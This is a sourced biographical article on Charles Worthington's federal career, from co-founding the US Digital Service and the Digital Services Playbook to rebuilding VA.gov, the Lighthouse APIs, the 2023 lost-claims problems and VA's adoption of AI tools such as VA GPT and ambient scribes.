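# Charles Worthington: From the US Digital Service to Chief Technology and AI Officer at Veterans Affairs

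## Early career and the founding of the US Digital Service, to 2017

Charles Worthington is a software developer and product designer who worked in the US federal government from 2013 to March 2026. He helped start the US Digital Service (USDS), a White House technology team that launched in August 2014 to improve federal online services. He then spent almost nine years at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces.

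At VA, Worthington worked in the Office of Information and Technology (OIT), which builds, buys and runs the department's computer systems. A chief information officer heads OIT. Worthington was chief technology officer (CTO), a separate role responsible for guiding technology strategy and leading the in-house digital teams.

The fullest outline of Worthington's career is *Charles Worthington*, an official biography from 2025 in the records of Congress. FedScoop's March 2026 news summary, *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*, relied partly on a congressional biography and Worthington's LinkedIn profile, so its agreement with the official biography is weak confirmation. The information about Worthington's jobs before government comes from *Charles Worthington*, a profile on govCDOiq, a website about federal data officials. MeriTalk's *VA CTO, CAIO Charles Worthington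 Departs Agency* is the source for the handover when Worthington left Veterans Affairs.

| Dates | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | Manager at Altman Vilandrie & Co.; founder of Gray Duck Labs; creator of Preamp.fm | govCDOiq |
| From 2013 | Presidential Innovation Fellow, Department of Energy | FedScoop, govCDOiq |
| About 2014 | Senior adviser to the US CTO, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | govCDOiq |
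| About mid-2014 to 2017 | USDS, for a time as acting deputy administrator | FedScoop |
| May 2017 to March 2026 | VA, as chief technology officer and, by February 2024, also chief AI officer | FedScoop, MeriTalk |

The "about" dates are estimates. FedScoop reports that Worthington spent nearly three years at USDS, and counting back from May 2017 gives a start date in mid-2014.

### Before government

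Worthington has a degree in social studies from Harvard. The earliest job that govCDOiq lists is at Altman Vilandrie & Co., a small management consultancy now called Altman Solon, where he advised large telecom and technology companies on adapting to the web and mobile phones. He also founded Gray Duck Labs, a firm that turned ideas into web and mobile products, and created Preamp.fm, doing all of the design and development himself. *Charles Worthington to Step Down as VA CTO & Chief AI Officer* (Edwards, 2026) cites his LinkedIn profile for two job titles, engagement manager at the consultancy and principal at Gray Duck Labs. The sources give no dates for his degree or this work.

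### A fellowship at the Department of Energy

Worthington joined the government through the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which began in 2012. The program brought in people from companies, non-profits and universities for "tours of duty" of six to twelve months and paired them with officials already working on a problem. The first class had 18 fellows on five projects, according to the White House (2013). Worthington's class, the second, had 43, according to an announcement from Mohr Davidow Ventures (2013), a venture capital firm with a partner in the class. Some fellows wrote software for the government's own use. The White House (2014) described a database of the prices agencies had paid for services, which purchasing officials could check before buying.

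Federal News Network's gallery of the second class listed Worthington under Open Data Initiatives, which aimed to publish government data so that outsiders could build products on it. The Department of Energy defined open data as information that is machine-readable, free to access and generally in an industry-standard format. The best-known example was Green Button, a standard format in which utilities let customers download their own energy use data. According to a May 2014 White House fact sheet, *Harnessing the Power of Data for a Clean, Secure, and Reliable Energy*, over 42 million household and business customers had access to it.

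Publishing data achieves little if nobody picks it up, and the department's answer was a year of prize contests, the American Energy Data Challenge, which it ran with the fellows. The rules, in the Department of Energy's *American Energy Data Challenge* (2013), set out four contests:

- The first asked for ideas. It ran from November 6 to 29, 2013, with $10,000 in prizes, as announced in the Department of Energy's *Introducing the American Energy Data Challenge* (2013).
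- Apps for Energy II asked software developers for working applications, between January 17 and March 9, 2014.
- Open Data by Design asked for graphics and other designs that made the data easier to understand. The department had planned to open it in mid-April 2014 and did so on June 4.
- The last contest asked for videos with bold proposals for changing the energy system. The department scheduled it for that summer.

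Entries to the first three had to use open data or Green Button data, and the judges were to reject anything that threatened privacy.

The apps contest is the best documented. The department held five hackathons, weekend events where teams build something quickly, in or near Washington, San Diego, Philadelphia, Boston and Los Angeles. Over 300 people came, according to the Department of Energy's *Second Round American Energy Data Challenge Winners Announced*, and each event had $2,500 in prizes. FEDweek reported that the Washington winner combined Green Button data with Zillow property listings to show house hunters a home's energy use. Near Philadelphia, Matt Solt won first prize for an app that showed the rebates for efficient appliances available at a given address. Technical.ly reported that second prize went to a pair who estimated a home's monthly utility cost from its property listing.

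Seven hackathon winners entered the national contest, and three won prizes there. One was Wattz, which estimated the energy use of homes for people looking to rent or buy. The same company's other entry, WattBuddy, took the top prize. It showed people their own energy data on a tablet, according to *White House Energy Datapalooza*, the Department of Energy's account of the May 2014 event where the winners appeared.

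These results are modest. The announcements give the numbers of participants and prizes, but not how many people kept using the apps or how much energy was saved, and FEDweek thought the contests offered mostly bragging rights. Worthington was one of several organisers, and his contribution is hard to isolate. He spoke for the challenge on FedScoop's podcast *Data Vault* and was the person to ask for access keys to two of the department's building-energy APIs (application programming interfaces, defined ways for one program to request data from another). But the official notice named two other staff members, Christopher Irwin and Matthew Theall, as its contacts.

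### How USDS began

HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, failed at its launch in October 2013, a few months into the fellowship. A team of mostly private-sector engineers repaired it, and millions of people then signed up. In August 2014, the administration launched USDS on the same model. The White House's launch fact sheet, *Improving and Simplifying Digital Services*, named Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from the repair team, as the first USDS administrator.

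People who were there think this short version leaves too much out. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Our mission*, the idea of such a team had been around since 2012, and officials had been trying new ways of hiring and working since 2008. Emily Tavoulareas and Kathy Pham, both founding members, reached a similar view after six years of collecting an oral history. The Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* summarised their finding as years of groundwork before the crisis. Founders have some interest in saying the groundwork mattered, but the new White House unit had a head, a budget plan and two published handbooks within ten months, which is easier to believe if much of the thinking already existed.

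Worthington "helped lay the groundwork" for USDS, according to govCDOiq, while he was a senior adviser to the US CTO at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. No public biography lists HealthCare.gov among his projects, so the claim refers to planning the new team, not the rescue of the website.

The White House planned the US Digital Service as a small central team that would work inside other agencies' projects. According to the White House's *Delivering a Customer-Focused Government Through Smarter IT*, the team would hire specialists in procurement, human resources and finance as well as technologists, run as a pilot on existing money in 2014, and grow in 2015. Its sister unit, 18F, at the General Services Administration, would do more of the actual building.

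### The Digital Services Playbook

The clearest surviving product of this period is the Digital Services Playbook, which the White House released when it launched USDS. Worthington co-authored it, according to the congressional biography, but it is unclear who wrote which part because the launch documents name no authors. The introduction, reproduced in StratML's *U.S. Digital Services Playbook*, begins with the complaint that too many government digital projects work badly, arrive late or run over budget. Thirteen "plays" follow, each a short principle with a checklist and, usually, questions for the team.

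The Playbook's first three plays concern users: finding out what people need, addressing their whole experience online and offline, and making the service simple. The next four cover running a project with incremental development, better contracts, a single accountable leader and an experienced team. Three more are technical and cover modern software, flexible hosting and automated testing. The final three cover security and privacy, using data to make decisions, and working in the open. For openness, the Playbook recommends that agencies offer their data through bulk downloads and APIs, which is close to what Worthington had been promoting at the Department of Energy.

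Several plays set stricter requirements than their titles suggest. In the U.S. Digital Service's published text, Play 4, on incremental development, gives a team at most three months from the start of a project to release a "minimum viable product", the smallest working version that solves a central need. The team should then release improvements several times a month and test them with users, so that design mistakes surface while they are still easy to fix.

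Play 6 requires one "product owner" with the authority to assign work and to make the business, product and technical decisions. The play's test question, what it takes for this person to add or remove a feature, is a good one. If a committee has to approve the change, the project has no product owner, even if the organisation chart names one.

Play 10 calls for automated tests of everything a user can do, and for load tests, which simulate heavy traffic, before any public launch. Readers in August 2014 would have thought of HealthCare.gov, which had failed at its launch the previous October.

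Play 5, on budgets and contracts, matters most for changing the old habits, because agencies pay outside firms to write much of their software. It calls for contracts with frequent deliverables instead of milestones many months apart. The contracts must also let the government team change priorities as it learns, give the government control of the software and data it pays for, and require the vendor to fix defects the public finds during a warranty period at no extra cost. The U.S. Digital Service's *Acquisition Principles* similarly advised agencies to pay for results instead of time and to keep technical requirements out of contracts, since better methods may appear before the work ends.

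The White House published a companion guide, the TechFAR Handbook, to answer the objection that federal law forbids this kind of buying. It was named after the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rules for government purchasing. According to the handbook, the rules already allowed agencies to buy software in small steps, but officials read them too narrowly for lack of guidance. If that is right, a handbook can do some good without any new law, though the White House had an interest in this explanation because it was offering the guidance. The Playbook was also only a guide, so agencies that preferred their old contracts could keep them.

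Outside reaction was favorable but measured. Khokhar, on the World Bank's data blog, expected such high-profile guidelines to help change norms in public-sector technology, but agreed with the writer Alex Howard that one small team would not fix everything. In an interview that the political scientist Don Moynihan published as *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, Pham told him that state and local governments used the Playbook when they started their own digital services.

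### Recruiting, agency projects and the deputy's post

According to his congressional biography, Worthington also "led the recruiting effort" for more than 150 engineers, designers and managers from leading technology companies. The number is plausible, since NationSwell put the USDS team at 153 people around the end of the Obama administration.

The claim that Worthington led recruiting needs qualifying. In the U.S. Digital Service's *Kathy Pham*, an interview on leaving USDS, Pham credited Jennifer Anastasoff with heading talent from the beginning and working out how to bring people in. Pham and Tavoulareas also describe a dedicated talent team, which dated from the founding and judged candidates on how they worked with others as well as on technical skill. Worthington did some of this work himself. In *Interviewing with the USDS*, compwron (2016), an unsuccessful applicant from 2015, recalled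 him as an informative interviewer who asked good questions, including why the applicant wanted the job and what they were passionate about. The claim that Worthington led recruiting is compatible with Pham's account if he led a recruiting drive within an operation that Anastasoff headed, but on this evidence both deserve credit.

Less is public about the projects. The biography lists "digital service engagements" at Citizenship and Immigration Services, the Small Business Administration, and the Departments of Transportation and the Interior, but gives no outcomes. USDS's work included modernising online applications for immigration visas, but nothing links Worthington to a particular part of that work.

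The general method is better known. Tavoulareas and Pham write that a USDS project began with a "discovery sprint". The team usually spent two weeks watching how a service worked in practice and talking to the people who ran or used it before proposing a fix. They add that the technology was more often than not the easy part.

Worthington also served as acting deputy administrator of USDS, according to FedScoop, which gives no dates. Haley Van Dyck was Dickerson's deputy in the summer of 2015, when FedScoop published *3 things we learned from the USDS Medium interview*. In January 2017 the engineer Matt Cutts announced that he was leaving Google to stay on as acting administrator (Fortune, 2017). It seems most likely that Worthington was acting deputy during the roughly four months between that leadership change and his move to VA in May 2017, but this is a guess based on who held which post,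 and he may have served earlier.

### Who created USDS?

Worthington describes himself on Bluesky as "co-creator of the U.S. Digital Service". FedScoop wrote that he "co-created" it and Edwards that he "helped co-found" it, while the congressional biography uses the milder "helped create".

Many other people have similar titles. NationSwell called Van Dyck a co-founder. Statecraft's *How to Actually Implement a Policy* introduced Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy US CTO, as someone who helped found USDS. Tavoulareas and Pham are founding members, and Tavoulareas also co-founded its first agency team, at VA. USDS credited President Obama on its own website. These titles are common partly because USDS described itself as a White House "start-up", as Schulte (2018) observed in *United States Digital Service*, and a start-up has founders where a government office normally just has early staff.

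The best evidence that Worthington helped create USDS comes from Pham, who had no stake in his title. Pham joined in late 2014, when USDS had about 12 people, and named Worthington among those who had already been working for some time to connect technology and government. Along with the advisory post and the Playbook, Pham's account places him in the small group that shaped USDS before and just after its launch. "Co-creator" is fair if it means one of perhaps a dozen or more people, though readers could wrongly take it to mean one of two or three founders. Dickerson and Van Dyck held the senior posts.

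### The case for terms of public service

Worthington has taught graduate courses on digital government as an adjunct professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. He has also argued publicly for more technologists to follow his route. In Freed's profile *Charles Worthington*, he compares technology with law, finance and medicine, where a period of public service is normal and even prestigious. New lawyers compete to clerk for judges, for example, and becoming a judge late in a career is an honour. Worthington wants the technology industry to build the same culture, so that people can serve at several stages of their careers and move in the other direction too.

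One reason to keep the terms short, Tavoulareas told Moynihan, is that outsiders who stay too long adapt to the system and stop pushing against it. In her view, outsiders are useful because they do not share an institution's habits. She found this uncomfortable to say in 2025, after President Trump had renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and a new group of outsiders had done what she regards as great damage.

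USDS hiring also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 13 former Google employees among the early USDS staff and pointed out that temporary advisers could return to their companies. Courts face a similar problem with clerks who leave for law firms, but a clerk works for a judge who stays. The comparison holds for technologists only if an agency has permanent staff who can direct them and keep their software running after they leave.

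In practice, the short term of service seems to work best as a way to recruit people. Pham took what she thought would be a brief sabbatical from Google and stayed three and a half years. Worthington signed up for a fellowship of at most a year and stayed in government for almost thirteen.

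## Rebuilding VA's online services as chief technology officer, from 2017

Worthington became VA's CTO in May 2017, four months after Marina Martin left the post. The best source for this is the Belfer Center's 2020 case study, *Improving Veterans' Digital Experience Across Presidential Administrations*. His VA biography in congressional records gives the same month for his arrival at VA. Neither cites a formal notice of appointment. The case study relies on interviews with Martin, Worthington and Matt Lira, a White House official who backed their team, so it is well informed but probably favorable to all three.

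Martin, now known as Marina Nitze, had been CTO since 2013, when she replaced Peter Levin (Nextgov, *VA Taps White House Tech Adviser Marina Martin as New CTO*, 2013). Worthington, then an innovation fellow, helped her with "A 21st Century VA", a booklet proposing one website for all of veterans' business with the department. Martin spent most of a paycheck on glossy copies and handed one to the new deputy secretary in an elevator, and within a week he told her to build the site.

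As a political appointee, Martin had to leave with the Obama administration. In November 2016 she began pushing for Worthington to succeed her, mainly because she thought he was good at getting rival groups to cooperate. She also split her job in two so that the VA Digital Service, the in-house team of engineers and designers, would have a director who could stay. Stacey Langer was the first director, followed by Marcy Jacobs in May 2017. While Worthington was CTO, Jacobs spent the next two years running the team that did most of the building.

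### An office for the CTO

On leaving in 2026, Worthington wrote that when he joined VA "the Office of the CTO didn't exist" and the VA Digital Service "didn't have an institutional home", as FedScoop reported. The post of CTO did exist, since Levin had held it for three years before Martin, but Martin started with no budget, staff or formal authority, according to the Belfer Center.

The office's founding date is not public. The U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran‑facing services through VA.gov* lists the office as a partner in the 2018 website relaunch, so it probably existed by then.

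According to FedScoop's *Looking for ‘balance,’ U.S. Digital Service team adapts to changes at VA*, the digital team had been in another part of OIT, with its own leadership and a charter with USDS. The charter expired in early 2019. Jacobs and her deputy, David Bao, left that October, and by March 2020 the remaining staff were working under Worthington.

At the time, USDS and VA's leadership were publicly at odds over software that VA was building for the MISSION Act, a 2018 law that widened veterans' access to private health care. USDS staff reviewed the software in early 2019, warned that it would disrupt doctors' work and reduce daily appointments, and advised VA to stop developing that version. ProPublica published the review in May. Robert Wilkie, the VA secretary, promised to refute all of it and said the team was not competent to write about policy.

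Worthington told FedScoop that the move happened gradually because the two groups had similar goals and skills. Eddie Hartwig, the deputy head of USDS, said the idea predated the published review, though he did not deny that the review had strained relations. Emily Tavoulareas, who had left the team in 2018, said more bluntly that the work goes elsewhere if the secretary's level is too toxic for it to happen there.

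These accounts are compatible. The merger may already have been planned, but a team that relied on its closeness to VA's top leaders had much less reason to stay independent once the secretary had turned on it. The merger made the team permanent, and VA began hiring designers and engineers directly. It also made the staff answer to the CIO, through Worthington, which presumably makes it harder for them to report frankly on the CIO's own projects. By 2026 the group had more than 100 people, according to Worthington's farewell post, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026).

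### Vets.gov, and who created it

Before the overhaul, a veteran might read about a benefit on one VA website, apply on another and check progress on a third. More than 400 sites served veterans, according to GovCIO Media's *USDS Builds One-Stop Shop on the New VA.Gov*. Most of the department's 532 online forms were PDFs that modern browsers could not use, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services through Vets.gov*.

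Martin's team built Vets.gov as a simpler alternative. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov*, the site went live on November 11, 2015, with plain-language pages on disability and education benefits, a facility finder and a tool for comparing what the GI Bill, the main education benefit, would pay at different schools. The team then added services one at a time.

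Martin and her team created Vets.gov, which launched 18 months before Worthington joined VA. He helped with the booklet that inspired the site and was CTO for its last year and a half. FedScoop incorrectly credited him with overseeing the site's creation, and his 2025 VA biography does not mention the site.

In mid-2016, before Worthington's time, the team ran into a problem that came back later. After it released a new online application for VA health care, applications doubled overnight and soon passed 500 a day, more than the older systems could process. Officials told Martin to switch the form off, and she refused. Fixing the main faults took a few hectic weeks. According to the Belfer Center, her team learned that a good form is of little use if the systems behind it cannot handle the data.

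### Merging the sites

Many of VA's executives were new in 2017 and did not know the digital team. Worthington spent his first months winning them over, including some who had disagreed with Martin. He organised an informal group of executives, later called the Digital Modernization Council, and got its members to agree on goals before debating websites. One goal was to make using VA online feel like using TurboTax, the tax preparation program, rather than filling out a form.

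Worthington's first visible success was improving online appointment scheduling. At a leadership conference in October 2017, a young veteran described searching for how to book a VA appointment. She found conflicting pages and a "mobile app" that was a website, and then could not log in. She called, but gave up after 15 minutes on hold. The next day David Shulkin, then VA secretary, told Worthington to fix the problem. A small team corrected the instructions across VA's sites, and use of online scheduling rose sharply within 45 days. Mazmanian (2018), in *VA.gov relaunches as a portal to benefits and services*, put the growth at 700 percent, though it may have started from a very low base.

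Around the same time, VA's customer experience office surveyed 3,400 veterans and found that they did not understand why VA had so many brands and websites. Vets.gov was one of these sites, with 1.8 million users a month, while the old VA.gov had about 10 million. The Belfer Center credits Worthington with the idea of merging the two and keeping the better-known address. In early 2018 he and the team persuaded VA's web governance board to support the plan, and about a dozen employees from across the department volunteered to work out the details.

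The old VA.gov mirrored VA's organisation chart, so the team looked at usage data and talked to veterans to find the 20 things that 80 percent of visitors came for. The team put these at the front of the new site, as Jacobs explained in Nextgov's *After Listening to Veterans, VA Put All Its Services on One Website* (2018). More than 5,000 people took part in the research overall.

A personal homepage, live by July 2018, showed a veteran's claims, appointments, prescriptions and messages together and let veterans change their address once for all of VA. Another VA office first had to connect the 87 systems that held contact details.

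The launch was uneventful, as planned. The team had put the new site on a public preview address months earlier and gradually sent Vets.gov visitors there, so it found several bugs before most people saw the site. VA switched everyone over at 6 p.m. on November 7, 2018, four days ahead of schedule, and most of the launch staff had gone home by 9 p.m.

Average satisfaction with the modernised pages rose from 53 to over 69, according to the U.S. Digital Service. The Belfer Center reported a 52 percent increase in online health care applications in the following months. Satisfaction is a better measure than traffic, but USDS was evaluating its own project, and neither figure shows whether VA correctly processed forms after veterans sent them.

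For the VA.gov relaunch, Worthington found the allies and pushed for the merger, Jacobs led the digital team, and three contractor teams worked with them. Worthington spoke for the project as CTO (Hoffman, 2018, *Veterans Affairs CTO Explains How it Relaunched VA.gov*), but Jacobs usually represented it in public.

### Lighthouse and outside developers

VA was also opening its data to other organisations' apps through its Lighthouse platform, a collection of APIs that let outside programs request VA data or submit claims without direct access to the underlying systems. The department compared it to a waiter who takes an order to the kitchen and brings back the food.

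VA announced a test version in March 2018. By December it had released a website for developers and two APIs, according to the department. The Facilities API provides information on VA locations, and the Benefits Intake API accepts claims digitally instead of on paper. The first Health API followed on December 4, 2018. It used FHIR, a common standard for health records, so developers did not have to learn a format unique to VA.

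Suppose a veteran wants an outside app to show their VA prescriptions. The request works roughly like this:

1. The developer applies for a key and tests the app in a "sandbox", a practice environment. VA gives access to the live service only after a demonstration, according to VA Lighthouse's *vets api clients*.
2. The veteran opens the app and chooses to connect it to VA. The app sends them to VA's sign-in service.
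3. The veteran sees what information the app wants and decides whether to allow it, as explained in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Connected apps FAQs*.
4. VA sends the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The token works like a visitor's badge that opens only certain doors. In an example from the Department of Veterans Affairs' *OAuth 2.0*, a permission called "prescription.read" lets an app retrieve prescription data.
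5. The app sends its request with the token. The API gets the data from VA's records and returns it to the app.

As an extra safeguard, a phone app creates a secret before sign-in and must present it when it exchanges the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

A veteran can disconnect an app at any time, but this only stops new data from flowing. The app may keep the data it already has, and the veteran must ask its maker to delete it. GovCIO Media's *VA's Lighthouse Program Guides Way for IT Transformation* reports that Dominic Cussatt, VA's deputy CIO, said VA was not giving veterans' data to vendors. This is true in that the veteran makes the decision, but the vendor can still end up with a copy.

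The best-known use of VA's Health API is Apple's Health app, which VA opened to veterans nationwide in November 2019. VA said the API had just passed 2,000 users, a small number for a system with about 6 million patients. Android and web apps followed in 2020. The Benefits Intake API may have mattered more at first, since digital submissions grew to over 5 percent of veterans' claims after its release, according to Executive Gov.

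Worthington's role in Lighthouse is unclear. The congressional biography mentions efforts to "increase health data interoperability" but not Lighthouse. VA's announcements quote its secretaries, and the 2019 article by GovCIO Media identifies Drew Myklegard as head of API management. As CTO, Worthington may well have supported the work, but on this evidence Myklegard and his colleagues deserve the credit.

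### The mobile app, cloud and other work

VA launched its main mobile app, VA: Health and Benefits, in 2021. Veterans use it to schedule health care visits and look up their benefits. Worthington's VA biography attributes the app to the digital modernisation effort he guided, and his farewell post credits his team. FedScoop, based on his biography and LinkedIn profile, also credits him with launching VA Notify, which sends veterans texts and emails.

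VA made its most important decision on cloud computing before Worthington became chief technology officer. In 2015 its inspector general objected to commercial cloud services, partly because investigators were used to seizing physical computers. Officials told Martin that VA could not "put the cloud in an evidence bag". Shawn Arnwine, a member of her team, worked with the inspector general to change the policy, first for Vets.gov and then as a basis for other systems. The biography describes Worthington as "supporting" VA's adoption of the cloud, which seems accurate.

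Outside VA, Worthington served for four years on the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, according to FedScoop. The fund pays for technology upgrades at federal agencies, and its board reviews their proposals. There is no public account of how he voted or which projects he favored.

### Lost claims in 2023

In 2023 VA disclosed four faults in its online services, two of them years old.

| Form | Veterans affected | Fault | Timing | Source |
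|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability claims | About 32,000 | VA's systems did not set up the claims | Began in 2018; VA told Congress in January 2023 | House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
| Adding or removing dependents | Over 81,000 | VA did not process the requests | Began in 2011; VA saw the first signs in 2021 | DelBene, Federal News Network |
| Intent to file a claim | About 5,600 | Error messages near a deadline | August 2023 | House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
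| Appeals | Up to about 3,150 | A page did not load | VA found it in September 2023 | DelBene |

The lost disability claims are the most troubling problem. Matt Rosendale, who chaired the hearing published as *Examining VA.gov* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), said the website showed no sign of an error, so veterans assumed VA was just slow. VA then took seven months to write to them.

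The intent-to-file errors were more visible. An intent to file is a short notice that protects the date from which VA pays a benefit, and veterans were rushing to meet a deadline under the PACT Act, a 2022 law on toxic exposure. The Veterans Health Administration reported in *High volume of online PACT Act claims* (2023) that about 18 percent of those who filed on August 8 had trouble, and it promised that nobody would lose a day of benefits.

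Kurt DelBene, then VA's CIO, told the September hearing that the faults affected a small percentage of the website's traffic. This is true but not very informative, because many visitors file nothing. FedScoop's *VA failed to properly process 56,000 dependent claims* reports that about 574,000 veterans had filed such requests online. So roughly one in ten had failed, and VA's later count of 81,000 would make it one in seven.

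Worthington testified under oath beside DelBene. He said that "we did not have a fast enough ability to identify these issues" and called the delay unacceptable. He also said that a dozen or more people were meeting daily to improve monitoring and that a dashboard now tracked whether each benefits form reached the systems behind the website.

DelBene (2023) updated Congress that December in *Reexamining VA.gov*. VA had brought together 56 automatic monitors covering 80 percent of the site's most important features, and a government employee was to learn of any significant fault within 24 hours of detection. Failed disability and dependency claims would now go to a central mail portal for processing. VA had set up 25,257 of the lost disability claims and decided 89 percent of those, but had finished only 37.5 percent of the dependency reviews. DelBene said the root causes lay in VA's old systems.

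Worthington seems to have been partly responsible for this. The dependency fault was six years old when he arrived, and he did not run the benefits systems. But the disability claims began to disappear in 2018, when he was chief technology officer, and his team was responsible for monitoring the website. The same team had seen in 2016 what happens when a popular form feeds a weak system, yet it seems to have kept adding services faster than it built ways to check them.

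At the same hearing, Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said VA.gov still failed blind and low-vision veterans, some of whom had lost their sight because of their service. Vets.gov had launched eight years earlier with better accessibility as one of its features.

In 2024, VA's inspector general found another delay, this time in establishing supplemental claims, which veterans file when they disagree with a decision and have new evidence (VA OIG, *Software Delayed the Establishment of Supplemental Claims for Appeals of Benefits Decisions*, 2024).

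### What the usage figures measure

In his farewell post, Worthington wrote that VA.gov had about 18 million users a month and processed more than 100 million transactions a year. The mobile app had over 4 million downloads, about 1.8 million monthly users and a 4.8-star rating in Apple's App Store, as Edwards reported. These are Worthington's own figures, but the 18 million is consistent with the growth in VA's earlier reports, from about 10 million monthly visitors in 2018 to nearly 14 million in 2023.

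The numbers are good evidence that veterans use these services, but weak evidence that the services work. In August 2023, the month of the PACT Act errors, VA.gov had over 19 million users, more than in a typical month in 2026. Traffic also rises when veterans return repeatedly to look for a missing claim. The star rating is some evidence of quality, but it only covers people who chose to leave one. A better test would be how many submitted forms reach a claims worker, and how quickly, which is close to what the 2023 dashboard began to track.

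### The redesign of November 2026

VA redesigned the site again eight months after Worthington left. The new homepage launched around Veterans Day 2026 with a single sign-on, searches in ordinary language, partly prefilled forms, and "magic links", which usually let people sign in from an email without a password. VA said it drew on nearly 90,000 survey responses and testing with veterans, according to *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming* (Will, 2026).

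Some of this finishes work from 2018. At the time, Jacobs wondered whether veterans should have to keep using three kinds of login, and her colleague Chris Johnston told FCW (2018) that veterans were "super-frustrated" at having to repeat information. Zack Schwartz, a senior OIT official, said more releases would come around January 2027. His team is studying how AI models navigate VA.gov, because some veterans now use them to deal with the department.

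## Leading VA's adoption of AI, 2024 to 2026

### A second title

Worthington probably became VA's chief AI officer in late 2023, while remaining CTO. A chief AI officer is responsible for an agency's use of AI and for managing its risks. VA does not seem to have published a notice of the appointment, but Worthington told Congress in September 2025 that he had held the post for about two years. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*, the first public mention of the title came on February 15, 2024, when he testified to a House subcommittee in both roles.

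An October 2023 executive order required every federal agency to name a chief AI officer. White House guidance made these officials responsible for coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks.

The Trump administration replaced the guidance in April 2025. Worthington summarised the new version for colleagues in emails later published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. A CAIO now had to manage and categorise the agency's list of AI uses, set its strategy and encourage adoption. "High-impact" AI, which includes many uses in health care and benefits, still needed testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.

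Worthington shared authority over medical AI with the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics. In 2024, VHA had its own chief AI officer, Gil Alterovitz, who also directed its National AI Institute. VHA accounted for 82 percent of the AI uses VA reported that year. For most medical programs, Worthington's team handled the department-wide rules and the public list of AI uses, while VHA ran the tools.

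### Starting from the problem

In an October 2024 interview with Nextgov/FCW, Worthington said he liked to start with a problem and then work out which technology might fit, buying it if necessary. His example was clinician burnout. Doctors spend much of a visit typing, so VA looked for software that could take the notes.

In February 2024, Worthington testified to lawmakers that VA must adopt AI "with proper controls, oversight, and security" and was taking "a measured approach" (Worthington, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence at VA*). By September 2025 he was promising to "aggressively deploy" it. The change is smaller than these quotes suggest, since he had told FedScoop in June 2024 that VA was "pretty aggressively piloting" AI note-taking tools.

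In an email on April 4, 2025, Worthington told other VA officials that the new rules kept many of the old requirements in slimmer form, and that VA should "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". Six days later he drafted a message to VA's AI Governance Council and asked Karen Brazell, another official, to approve it. He liked the policy's emphasis on action and results over studies and analysis. On April 22 he was still waiting for her approval, and he summed up the policy as "aggressive in seizing AI opportunity, while implementing common sense safeguards".

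Some of Worthington's enthusiasm may have been tactical, since he was writing to people whose approval he needed. But he had already reached much the same conclusion in the April 4 email, before he asked for anything.

The emails also show that he had little freedom. He could not write to his own council without permission. On April 16 he had to ask another agency to let him keep one of VA's few AI experts, who was working from home in Louisville while VA looked for a desk to satisfy its return-to-office policy. The agency agreed within the hour.

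### VA GPT, the staff assistant

OIT piloted VA GPT, a chatbot on the department's own network that drafts emails and summarises documents and meeting notes. In his farewell post, Worthington said the share of employees with access to generative AI rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in one year (MeriTalk, 2026).

It is unclear exactly when access reached 100 percent. Worthington told a September 2025 hearing that all employees now had access, but his written statement listed this as a goal for the next 12 months (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In October, the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), still described access to such tools as limited. Perhaps the rollout had only just finished and the documents were out of date.

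Far fewer people used VA GPT than could have. The written statement reported 85,000 users, and the strategy reported over 100,000. Edwards, citing the farewell post, reported that the team had enabled more than 120,000 employees to use AI. If all of VA's more than 400,000 staff had access, that figure probably counts those who had tried the tools or signed up, which would be about 30 percent of the workforce. None of these figures measures how often people used the tools.

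Worthington's best-known claim for VA GPT is that it saves users over two hours a week, or 2.5 hours in the written statement. The figure comes from a survey of users, in which over 80 percent agreed that the tool made them more efficient. The survey is decent evidence that many users find VA GPT helpful, but poor evidence of how much time VA saved. People are bad at estimating time they did not spend, those who like a tool may be more likely to answer, and VA did not report a comparison with staff who went without it. The average also does not cover employees who never opened the chatbot.

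The tool may still be good value even if the estimate is far too high. VA put the cost at $1.25 per user per month, which is less than the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time. The bigger uncertainty is how much harm mistakes do, especially in medical work.

OIT also gave more than 2,000 developers GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they work. In his April 2025 email, Worthington credited a fellow on his team with leading this effort and reported savings of over four hours a week per survey respondent. By September the figure was over eight hours, perhaps because the tools had improved or a different group had answered the survey.

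### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records a medical visit with the veteran's permission, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinician's notes. VA found its scribe suppliers partly through the AI Tech Sprint, a contest required by the 2023 executive order, with up to $1 million in prizes. The contest had two tracks, one for note-taking and one for processing paper medical records.

Abridge was one of the contest's two winners and Knowtex was a finalist, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. In July 2024 VA said it planned to hire Abridge and Nuance, a Microsoft company, without further competition, but Knowtex later took Nuance's place. Abridge's contract was reportedly worth $5.3 million.

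VA launched its AI scribe in October 2025, after planning a pilot at ten sites. More than 2,500 providers had used it by the time Worthington left. He had promoted scribes since at least 2024 and counted them among his team's achievements, but VHA's Digital Health Office was more closely involved in the daily work. Donna Hill, the office's director of operations for AI, said in *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025) that veterans felt more connected to a provider who was not typing.

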